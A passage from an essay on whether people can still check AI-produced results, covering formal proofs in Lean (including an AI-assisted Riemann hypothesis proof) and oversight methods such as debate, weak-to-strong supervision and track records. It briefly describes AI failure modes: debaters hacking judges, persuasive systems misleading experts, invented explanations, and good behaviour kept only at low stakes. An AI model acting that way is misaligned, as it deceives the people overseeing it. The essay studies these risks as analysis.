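| Self-improvement | Each AI designs a better one, and people score it on problems with known answers | A model that never helps to build another produces arguments that no expert can assess |
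| Failure of prediction | Nobody can foresee what a machine will discover next, but each discovery comes with a short proof | Every year a machine recommends keeping the same energy policy, and nobody can tell whether that policy is best |

The growth case is less clear for the volume version. If every new product needed its own inspection, output that doubled every month would soon overwhelm the inspectors. Buyers of ordinary goods avoid this problem because they need to test only a few of a million identical bolts.

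Prediction is the easiest case to confuse with checking, because people often describe failures of both as losing track of machines. The definition in the University of Sydney article that disputed Altman's claim includes the loss of prediction and control but not the loss of checking. People predict a result before it arrives and check it afterwards, so they can fail at one and succeed at the other. They can also keep control of a machine whose results they can't check, by not acting on those results.

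Self-improvement is more closely linked to checking in practice. In Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), one sign that AI had not reached full recursive self-improvement was that people still chose research goals, validated results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. By that standard, AI research would move closer to full self-improvement if people stopped validating results. But a company might stop because checks are slow and a competitor has dropped them, even though its experts could still carry them out. It could then resume checking the next week, which would be impossible if its experts had met the capacity version and were no longer able to check.

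## Test cases from mathematics

Mathematics is the strictest test of the checking limit, because mathematicians agree unusually closely on what counts as correct. Proofs too long for anyone to read also existed decades before AI wrote one. Whether such a proof crosses the limit depends on whether "the experts" checking it are one person working by hand, a whole profession working by hand, or people using software.

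### Three proofs before AI

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions sharing a border have the same colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They drew up a list of arrangements of regions, nearly 1,500 in the published version, and showed that the smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of them. They then used about 1,200 hours of computer time to show that it could not contain any, so no such map exists. Some arrangements sit inside a ring of 14 regions, which can be coloured with four colours in 199,291 essentially different ways, so nobody could realistically have done all the checking by hand.

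In the 1990s another team cut the list to 633 arrangements but still needed a computer. Georges Gonthier confirmed the theorem in 2005 with a formal proof in Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean. The best-known mistake in the original proof was in the part that people had checked by hand, and Appel and Haken had repaired it long before 2005.

The classification of finite simple groups raised a similar problem with almost no use of computers. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. Each belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The proof fills more than 10,000 pages, in hundreds of papers by about 100 authors. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that it was complete, but one large case had a gap. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed it only in 2004, with about 1,200 more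 pages. So for two decades mathematicians relied on an unfinished proof that hardly anyone could have read in full.

The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a grocer's stack of oranges, which fills about 74% of space. Thomas Hales, helped by his student Samuel Ferguson, announced a proof in 1998 that combined some 300 pages of text with a huge amount of computation. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to 12 referees. After four years, their leader reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not certify all the calculations. The editor told Hales that the referees had "run out of energy". Hales then organised a formal proof, which his team finished in 2014. Hales reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that the formal proof took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines.

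For most purposes 99% is enough, and it may well be better than ordinary refereeing achieves. But mathematicians build theorems on other theorems. If a result relied on 70 others, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 70 were true would be only about 50%.

The referees' trouble also makes the capacity and volume versions of the limit harder to separate. The referees could check any single calculation in Hales's proof, but this one result contained more calculations than 12 people could get through.

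### Whether a proof has to be surveyable

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the four-colour theorem had changed what mathematical knowledge is. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, he wrote that proofs had always been *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician could read through all of a proof and see that it was right. Nobody had surveyed Appel and Haken's proof, because a computer had done an essential part of it. People believed that part because they believed the machine had worked properly, which is a belief about the physical world. Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians who accept the theorem must also accept that some mathematical knowledge rests on something like an experiment.

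Tymoczko illustrated this with a story about Martian mathematicians and a genius called Simon. At first Simon proves his theorems in the usual way. Later his proofs become too long for the others to follow, and eventually he just announces results. The others trust him so much that "Simon says" becomes an accepted step in their own proofs. Tymoczko thought "by computer" played the same role in Appel and Haken's argument.

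Paul Teller replied to Tymoczko in *Computer Proof* in 1980 that surveyability is not part of what makes something a proof. People need surveyability only to find out whether they have a proof. Mathematicians have always used aids for that, including paper, and a new aid changes their methods but not what they are looking for. Teller seems right about the word "proof", but Tymoczko could accept his point and still say that the *knowledge* now depends partly on machines.

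Tyler Burge answered that version of the argument in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). Someone who learns a theorem from a colleague has to hear or read the colleague's words, but Burge thought the senses only give access to the theorem and are not evidence for it. In his view, people are entitled to accept what an apparently rational source presents as true unless they have a reason for doubt. He argued that the same can hold for a computer, so knowledge gained from one need not be empirical.

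Burge's exception matters more now than in 1998. People have many reasons to doubt an AI's unsupported word, since models often produce convincing proofs that are wrong. Simon is therefore a good comparison for a model that writes long proofs in prose, but not for one whose proof goes through a proof checker, because then nobody has to trust the prover. People still have to trust the checker, and to that extent Tymoczko's point holds.

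### Why a proof checker works however clever the prover is

A chess arbiter who plays badly can still confirm that every move in a grandmaster's game was legal and that the final position is checkmate. Proof checkers such as Lean work in a similar way. In Lean, a small program called the kernel makes the final decision by testing each step of a proof against a fixed set of logical rules. A longer proof takes longer to check, but the depth of its ideas doesn't make any step harder to test.

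The prover's ability matters in one respect, because a very capable AI could look for a flaw in the kernel. Lean, for example, had a soundness bug, a flaw that lets a false proof through, and its developer published an account of it in August 2026. The main defence is to use several kernels written by different people in different programming languages. Disagreement between them exposes bugs that none would catch alone, according to a June presentation from Lean (2026).

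The checker also takes its axioms as given. Of Lean's three standard axioms, the first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, the second is the axiom of choice, and the third lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as identical. Hales describes how Benjamin Werner translated a logic like Lean's into ordinary set theory in 1997, with some extra assumptions about very large sets. So most mathematicians who trust set theory have little reason to worry about Lean's axioms, but people still have to decide which axioms to accept.

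### How people verified the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that all the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones, have real part 1/2. If true, it would give the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

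On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, along with a generalised version for a family of related functions. He posted a four-page note and an archive of Lean code instead of an ordinary paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes the archive as 175,187 files with about 17 million lines and 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Alpöge and Claude had also drafted a prose version, but it ran past 250,000 pages and he chose not to publish it. Reading the code once, at ten seconds per line and eight hours a day, would take more than 23 working years.

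Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out four questions to ask about any such code, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). They became the standard for judging Alpöge's:

1. Does the formal statement express the theorem that mathematicians mean?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement, rather than a similar one?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in Lean?

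The first question was unusually easy to answer because people had already written the formal statement. It is in Mathlib, the shared library of formal mathematics for Lean, and Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reported it well before the proof existed. In words, if zeta is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2(n + 1), then the real part of s is 1/2. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so the excluded numbers are −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are exactly the trivial zeros. The statement also excludes 1 because Lean assigns zeta a value there, although the function has no proper one.

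Volunteers had answered most of the other questions within a day. Sutherland (2026) logged his checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. He recorded that all the files compiled and that the main theorems depended only on the three standard axioms. The independent kernel nanoda accepted the proof after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Another, con-leche, took just over three minutes. A third, lean4lean, hit its default time limit on five of the 175,187 files and accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit.

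On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in the result. The communities had stated the hypothesis in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to that statement. They ran the kernels on an exported copy of the proof, which contained no program that could interfere with the kernels. Two of the kernels have formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

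Maier mentions another check on the statement. Combined with an existing formalisation, the proof yields Robin's inequality, a bound on the sum of a number's divisors that is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. A reader can understand that inequality without knowing how Lean defines the zeta function, so a mistake in the definition would probably have shown up there.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines and a more readable edition of about 300,000. Volunteers had already tried to shorten the original by deleting unused code, but they removed at most 8%, and the result never compiled. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) reports that they had also found that the final argument made up only 6.6% of the original proof. The rest built the tools the argument needed, many of which Mathlib lacked. The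 original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud machine, while the short version takes an hour or two on an ordinary 12-core computer. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the short version proves the same five theorems and that six kernels accepted it.

The Riemann proof is short enough that most mathematicians can run the check themselves. They would have had to take someone else's word for Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is 13 million lines long. When the company asked Buzzard to look at that proof earlier in 2026, his own machine ran out of memory, and he could compile the code only after Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores.

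### What people have understood of the proof

People knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true before anyone could explain why. Maier wrote on 22 November that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from beginning to end. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard making the same point: "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

Readers have since worked out the argument's overall structure. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into one hard estimate and two fairly standard steps. The estimate is an upper bound on certain weighted sums over the primes. The next step shows that a zero to the right of the critical line would make those sums exceed the bound, so there are no zeros there. The last step rules out zeros to the left, because the symmetry of the zeta function would give each one a mirror image to the right.

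Most of the difficulty is in the estimate, and neither of the two fullest attempts at a human account proves it. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, reduces the estimate to 13 hypotheses in classical language but proves none of them outright. On 2 December, Holtz (2026) gave a much shorter derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* but left the key arithmetic bound unproved. So after 12 days, human readers could follow why the estimate implies the Riemann hypothesis, but still relied on Lean for the estimate itself.

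This is fast progress for a difficult proof. Hundreds of mathematicians attended the number theorist Jack Thorne's lecture on the proof in Cambridge on 1 December, according to Plus' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. If understanding keeps growing like this, mathematicians will have checked the Riemann proof before they understood it, the reverse of the usual order.

### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

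A formal statement can differ from the intended one in a small detail. Buzzard's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. A version that carelessly allows zero is false, because 0 + 0 = 0. That mistake is harmless because nobody can prove a false statement, but other mistakes are dangerous because they make a statement easier to prove while it still looks like the original.

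In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Buzzard reports that in around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but anyone who assumed that Lean had checked the main result whenever a paper came with code would have been wrong about 13% of the time.

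Sometimes the statement alone is long. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond what Mathlib already has. The classification of finite simple groups now has a formal proof from the company Axiom, but its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence that the statement's list of groups is complete, because omitting a group would make the theorem false. It is weaker evidence that the definitions are strict enough to exclude groups that don't belong.

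VP ≠ VNP raised the issue most sharply. The statement compares the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. Their formulas are identical except that half the determinant's terms have minus signs. Those signs allow shortcuts, so a computer can find the determinant of a 20-by-20 table in a few thousand steps, although the formula has more than two billion billion terms. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof with Lean code on 23 November.

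According to VentureBeat, Anthropic acknowledged in its paper that only AI readers had judged whether the formal statements matched the informal claims. This check matters because a formal version has to define what counts as a calculation, and a definition that accidentally left out subtraction would make the theorem far easier to prove. Mark Jerrum and Marc Snir proved that weaker result in 1982. Lean would accept a proof of either version, and its report would look the same.

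AI readers can catch such a slip, but they may share blind spots with the AI that wrote the definitions. A complexity theorist could check for it by reading only the statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof. The paper therefore describes a check that people had not yet done when the paper came out, but nothing suggests that they were unable to do it.

Such checks risk falling behind. Some enthusiasts want AI to formalise all of mathematics as soon as possible. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support the goal but warn that rushing would at best waste resources and more probably do lasting damage.

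### Results that were easier to check

Some important AI results are short. The Jacobian conjecture concerned systems of polynomial equations that turn one point into another. According to the conjecture, if a system's Jacobian determinant is a non-zero constant, another system of polynomials can always undo it. By July 2026 the AI model Fable had helped to find a counterexample in three dimensions. To check it, one confirms that the determinant is a non-zero constant and finds two different points that the system sends to the same place. No other system can undo this, because it could not send that place back to both points. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

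The disproof of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture took more work to check. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. The Decoder reported that month that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. That is more referees than usual, but they checked it in the ordinary way.

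OpenAI's October proof about Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, established that the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Although a computer had already checked the proof, a committee of five outside experts also examined it, and accepted it in November. One reason for having such a committee is that "well defined" can mean several things, and only people who know the problem can say whether a formal definition captures what physicists wanted. The committee also judged whether OpenAI had given proper credit, which no proof checker could do. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind the proof.

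*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis that the pseudonymous writer djbinder posted on LessWrong in December 2026, suggests that most AI results are not like the Jacobian counterexample. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. Among the top 300, only a fifth of the AI results were counterexamples, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Experts therefore can't count on short answers, but 32 famous problems in six months is not too many for the profession to examine.

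### Proofs that no computer has checked

AI proofs in ordinary prose are harder to judge than their length suggests. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians including the Fields Medalist Martin Hairer posted ten questions from their own research as a test called First Proof. They had already found answers, each about five pages or shorter, and kept them encrypted for about a week while AI systems tried the questions.

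OpenAI first thought six of its ten answers were probably correct, but withdrew one after the organisers published their comments and other mathematicians found problems with it. Google DeepMind entered an AI agent called Aletheia. Most of the experts who assessed its work accepted six answers, though they were not unanimous about one. Ten questions are a small sample, but specialists misjudged or disagreed about proofs of a few pages, while volunteers established within a day that a proof of 17 million lines was correct.

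OpenAI's October release supports the same conclusion, because the company has since retracted three of the papers, none of which had Lean code, over a sign error. Human proofs have the same weakness. On the day Alpöge announced his result, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), readers using AI models reported problems with it within hours. AI therefore helps people check prose proofs, though it also gives them more to check.

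### Which cases crossed the limit

In the table, "crossed" means that experts working in the stated way could not realistically have established that the result was correct.

| Result | One expert by hand | The profession by hand | Experts with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem | Crossed | Crossed | Not crossed |
| Classification of finite simple groups | Crossed | Not crossed, despite a gap of two decades | Not crossed, if someone reads the definitions |
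| Kepler conjecture | Crossed | Crossed | Not crossed since 2014 |
| Jacobian counterexample | Not crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| Unit distance disproof | Probably not crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| Yang–Mills existence | Unclear | Unclear | Not crossed |
| VP ≠ VNP | Unclear | Unclear | Not crossed, if someone reads the definitions |
| Riemann hypothesis, 17 million lines | Crossed | Crossed | Not crossed |
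| Riemann hypothesis, 76,000 lines | Unclear | Probably not crossed | Not crossed |

If experts have to check proofs by hand, mathematics crossed the limit in 1976 with a program that only worked through cases, and few people would call that the singularity. None of these results crossed the limit if experts may use proof checkers.

The Kepler conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis also show that people can become able to check a proof that they couldn't check at first. Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture was more than his referees could check in 2002, but it was fully checked in 2014. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was far too long for anyone to read on 20 November, and five days later a version 200 times shorter was available. Since results can move back within the limit of human checking, passing that limit is a poor candidate for a decisive turning point, at least for results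 that someone can formalise, which excludes much of physics.

### Whether correctness is what mathematicians want

Many mathematicians would say all this tests the wrong thing. The geometer William Thurston held that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, opens with that line and supports it with examples from his own career. One of his best results, he writes, took only a few pages to prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that such a theorem should exist and finding a language in which it became easy. Other mathematicians later built on the definitions, but his reputation came from a different theorem, which he proved using one of them. He thinks the profession rewards proofs too much and explanations too little, which leaves it badly prepared for machines that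 produce proofs.

Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a real proof has to be something people can share and understand, and that it has to give them insight. By that definition, nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis by the end of November. The definition captures what was missing, but it makes "proof" a matter of degree and date. The same Lean file would become a proof, unchanged, once enough people understood it. It seems clearer to say, with Teller, that the file was a proof all along and that people had yet to learn from it.

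A correct theorem is also useful before anyone understands it. Maier points out that thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis. Those results no longer depend on an unproved conjecture. But Thurston and Bessis are right that mathematicians hoped for more than this. Tao told the International Congress of Mathematicians in 2026 that the profession should give less credit for being first to a proof and more for "proof digestion", which includes explaining results, refereeing them and finding the right proof to replace the first one. Machines may eventually do much of that work too, and Claude has already helped to shorten the Riemann proof, but only people can tell whether an explanation has made them understand.

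## Checking results that no proof checker can decide

A proof checker helps only when someone can state a claim formally. Nobody can yet do that for the claim that a drug is safe or that a tax will work, so people check such claims in other ways, some far more reliable than others.

### A ladder of checks

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI systems that do research and ranks the available checks in eight tiers. It covers whether passing a check guarantees that the claim is true, and how hard it is for a system to pass without being right.

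| Tier | What does the checking | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A proof checker | Theorem proving |
| 2 | Tests that run the result | Software |
| 3 | A physical experiment or a simulator | Automated laboratories |
| 4 | Cited sources | Literature reviews |
| 5 | A stand-in for correctness, such as a score from a trained model | AI that adjusts its own experiments |
| 6 | A human expert | Joint work by people and AI |
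| 7 | Other AI agents, or activity logs | Teams of agents |
| 8 | The model's own judgment | AI that grades AI |

Human experts rank only sixth because a persuasive system can mislead them. Ranking citations above experts is debatable, since a genuine source may not support the conclusion, and it often takes an expert to notice.

Ding and colleagues found that most research agents worked in fields with weak checks, and the fewest worked in fields with the strongest checks. Of the 24 working systems they examined in detail, 20 had public code, but only nine had published the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run. Nine systems used their results to choose the next step, but only one of these, a 2020 materials-discovery platform called CAMEO, based that choice on physical measurements. The pattern may be weaker across science as a whole, because the survey concentrates on AI that does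 AI research. Its search also ended in June 2026, before that autumn's run of formal proofs.

A single result often contains claims that need different checks. When an AI system runs a telescope, follow-up observations can show whether it chose a good target but may not test its interpretation of a spectrum. Ding and colleagues warn that people tend to trust the less-checked claim because the other was checked well. It therefore makes more sense to ask which claims in a field are past the checking limit than whether the whole field is.

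### Software, biology and policy advice

The limit is clearest in software. A test shows whether a program gives the right output for a particular input, however capable the programmer was. But a function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, so a million tests cover almost none of them. Someone also has to decide what the right output is. Experts reach the limit when they can neither test the behaviour that matters in a program nor state it precisely enough for a formal proof.

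Biologists can test a machine's prediction by experiment, and the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the machine is. But the experiment may show only what happens, not why. Ding and colleagues point out that an AI chemist can follow a correct procedure, obtain a real measurement and attach an invented explanation that the experiment doesn't expose. The system may also confuse two materials without anyone noticing if they differ only in a feature that the laboratory doesn't measure.

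In medicine, the main obstacle to checking a result is often delay. Suppose an AI system predicts the outcome of a clinical trial that nobody has run. In a week, reviewers can confirm that its sources exist and that its reasoning is coherent. To find out whether the prediction is correct, they would have to run the trial, which might need ten years and a lot of money.

Even waiting may not be enough to check policy advice. If a government follows a machine's advice to cut a tax and growth then rises by half a point, nobody can observe the same country over the same years without the cut. Economists can sometimes compare similar regions or introduce a policy at random, which works for school meals or job training but not for a decision to go to war. People also disagree about what a policy should achieve. The limit of human checking is therefore closest for policy advice, and also least clearly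 defined. But people passed that limit long before AI, because experts couldn't check this kind of advice from human advisers either.

### When the experts' answers are wrong

Physicists have experiments, but much of their daily work is calculation, which they often check against another expert's answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 50 unpublished problems collected from specialists. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. One problem adapts a published black-hole calculation from five dimensions to four, and one of the original paper's authors took about a day to solve it.

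OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web, got 49 of the 50 final answers right at an average cost of under $3 each. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46, and an open-weight model from DeepSeek got 27. Each agent had only one run with web access, so differences of a few problems may be luck. No agent solved the problem Astra missed, which was to find an equation that produces a given curve.

Chandra and colleagues had at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they consulted the specialists, they found that Astra's answers were correct and the specialists' own solutions contained subtle errors. So on this set of problems, the specialists' original solutions contained more mistakes than Astra's.

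Mistakes in the reference answers limit what a test can measure. If four of 50 are wrong, a perfect model scores 92%, the same as a model that gets four problems wrong on a test with correct references. If the researchers rechecked a reference answer only when a model disagreed with it, they would also have missed any mistake that a specialist and the model had both taken from the same paper.

These physicists were still within the limit of human checking, however, because they could tell which answer was right once a disagreement gave them a reason to look again. An expert can give unreliable reference answers and still judge well between two answers.

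The test also covers only a late stage of research. Chandra and colleagues note that physicists first have to construct a theory and find a good question to ask about it, and in their experience agents choose questions poorly. Whether a question was worth asking can't be checked against a reference answer.

### Checking a sample, or one piece at a time

A random sample lets experts estimate how common errors are, but it is much less useful for finding rare ones. If one result in 10,000 contains a dangerous mistake, a random sample of 1,000 results would contain no such mistake about 90% of the time.

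In *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer*, Zong and Zhang (2026) propose a formula for deciding which claims to check first. It favours claims that are uncertain, consequential and neglected, and divides the expected benefit of a check by the resources it takes. If an error in one claim would do ten times as much harm as an error in another, and the claim takes five times the resources to check, it gets twice the priority. They also want to record how deep each check went, from a note on one figure to a full replication. Targeting checks this way makes good use of scarce experts, but it doesn't give the overall error rate, so people would need some random checks as well. Experts may also be unable to estimate how harmful an error would be in a result they don't understand.

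Another way to extend checking is to split a result into parts. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, proposes that authors publish each paper with a "blueprint", a diagram linking every claim to its evidence and assumptions. Reviewers could then check one link at a time instead of reconstructing the whole argument from prose. Developers use a similar idea in training when they score each step of a model's reasoning. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reports good results for step-by-step scoring in mathematics, where many steps have checkable answers, but states that it is too early to rank the method against others for open-ended work.

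Reviewers can approve every part of a result and still miss a flaw in the whole. One reviewer of a drug study might confirm the doses and another the statistics, while nobody asks whether the patients in the study resemble those who will take the drug. Someone still has to judge whether the parts together support the conclusion, and that may be the hardest thing to check.

### Debate before a human judge

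Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Two equally capable AI systems defend opposing answers, and a judge who could not have worked out the answer alone picks the winner. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute. Suppose two systems disagree about whether a 500-page report shows that a bridge is safe. If one of them points out that the calculation on page 212 assumes the wrong grade of steel, the judge may need to check only that page. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a variant in which the systems cooperate to find such a point instead of competing to persuade.

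In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experimental conditions with 507 people in total. The topics were little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life, and about half the judges held a false general belief about their topic. In the basic debate condition, each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer instead, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%).

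This is encouraging, but 57.6% is a low score when guessing gives 50%. The percentages imply 92 judges in that condition, so the margin of error is about ten points and the final score isn't clearly better than guessing. Some of the rise may also reflect the low starting point, because judges who guessed badly by chance the first time would tend to do better the second time. Combining judges helped, and accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when the researchers pooled their votes and weighted them by confidence.

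AI judges gained less. When no belief was planted in advance, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. This is a problem for developers who want weaker AI models to judge so that training can run without people.

The best-known failure of debate is *judge hacking*, in which debaters learn to exploit a judge's biases instead of arguing for the truth. Carro and colleagues describe an experiment in which training by debate made a model more accurate at mathematics, but the debaters also learned to hack the judge. This problem could get worse as models become more capable. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) recounts a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared four games that model oversight. Debate did best for a given gap in ability between supervisor and system, but in every game supervisors succeeded less often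 as the system they oversaw grew stronger.

A judge can also carry out a sound check badly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) therefore bases its guarantees on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the judge performs the check incorrectly. If these rates were 10% and 5%, a false claim would pass one check at most 15% of the time, and three independent checks at most about 0.3%. But an AI that had learned a judge's weaknesses could make all three checks fail together.

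### Weak supervisors and strong students

In *weak-to-strong supervision*, developers train a capable model, the student, on answers from a less capable one, the teacher. The teacher stands in for people who supervise machines smarter than themselves. The student can outperform its teacher because it doesn't learn all of the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher mislabels one photograph in ten at random, it may do little harm because there is no pattern to learn, but the student will probably learn a consistent mistake, such as labeling every wolf in snow as a dog.

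Researchers measure success by the *performance gap recovered*. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an experiment from April 2026 in which two human researchers spent seven days improving existing methods on two small Qwen models and reached 0.23. A team of Claude agents then worked for five more days, a total of 800 hours across the agents, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gain disappeared in production.

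Anthropic chose this problem partly because success is easy to score. But scoring requires correct answers, which people would lack when supervising a system past the checking limit. Li and Cai (2026) show why this matters in *Accuracy Is Not Value*. In one example, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on which mistakes the student can represent. They also construct two situations that look identical without the correct answers. Training on a certain teacher produces a student better than that teacher in one situation and worse in the other, and no method can reliably distinguish the two situations without those answers.

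A limited number of correct answers would resolve the uncertainty. Supervisors could take them from easier problems, but they would have to assume that the student makes the same kinds of mistakes on harder ones. The proofs assume that the student's output depends linearly on its training answers. This covers some simple methods, such as fitting a new final layer to a fixed model, but not the full retraining of a language model.

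### Relying on a source's record

Pesce proposes that people who can't judge an answer should judge its source by what happened after its earlier answers. The record would include every consultation, not only the famous successes. Each entry would give the exact answer, how people interpreted it, what they did, what followed, and where any failure occurred. People would set the criteria for success in advance, and someone independent of the source would apply them. Insurers could use the record to set premiums for relying on the source without understanding its answers. If no insurer would cover an action, people should treat that as a warning against it.

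This should work well for decisions that are frequent, quick to play out and easy to reverse. A delivery company that takes 10,000 routes a day from an AI system will soon know how good the routes are. Rare decisions, such as whether to go to war, give much less evidence. Being 95% confident that a source fails less than once in 1,000 uses requires about 3,000 recorded uses without a failure, far more than the number of times any government decides whether to go to war.

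People may then rely on a source's record on easier questions. Croesus tested seven oracles by having messengers ask what he was doing on a particular day. He was boiling a tortoise and a lamb in a bronze pot, and Delphi got it right. The answer was impressive, but it was poor evidence that Delphi could tell him whether to attack Persia.

Track records are also less useful when outcomes are slow. If a medicine's side effects take 20 years to appear, the record will describe an AI model that its developer replaced long ago. And if the harm is irreversible, the disaster itself may be the first evidence that a source is unreliable. Insurance that compensates a company for a failed product can't reverse a loss like the extinction of a species. An excellent record can also mislead, because a system that behaved well only when little was at stake would build one up too.

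### Whether people can keep up

Like Catalini and his co-authors, Ma argues that generating and checking scale differently. A better generator lets one person produce many more papers, but a better checker still has to examine each paper separately. Ma thinks better AI alone won't solve this, because careless authors can keep using worse systems, and journals and universities reward papers that merely look plausible.

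The point about careless authors is convincing, but the one about cost curves is less so. A thousand copies of an AI checker can examine a thousand papers at once, just as a thousand copies of a generator can write them. But people can't copy expert attention, so Ma's argument is strongest for checks that require it. Peer review is meant to be one of those checks, but Ma cites a report that AI had generated 21% of the reviews for a major AI conference. If nobody examines such reviews closely, other AI is doing the checking that human experts were meant to do.

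Expert attention could also become scarcer, as Romano feared, if students let AI think for them. In *Ascertaining Learning*, Osano (2026) argues that mathematics students learn to judge a calculation or a proof partly by struggling to produce their own. Osano therefore offers students the rule "construct before you delegate" and recommends that they delegate only as much as they can independently verify.

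Calculators raised similar fears, but numeracy didn't collapse. Osano explains that students learned the basics first and still had to formulate problems and write proofs themselves, because a calculator couldn't. Generative AI offers a plausible answer at every stage and often gives no sign when it is wrong. Osano argues this without measuring it, and leaves open whether students must construct before they can verify or whether that only reflects how mathematics has been taught. But training is already changing in physics. Chandra and colleagues write that some of their problems might once have been suitable first research projects, and that supervisors should no longer assign them just to obtain the answer.

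### A theorem about accurate and trusted systems

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove a limit of a different kind, in a paper for the 2026 FORC conference on responsible computing. They define three properties:

- A system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may say "don't know".
- A group *trusts* a system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate.
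- A system has *human-level reasoning* if, whenever a person can prove the answer to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it.

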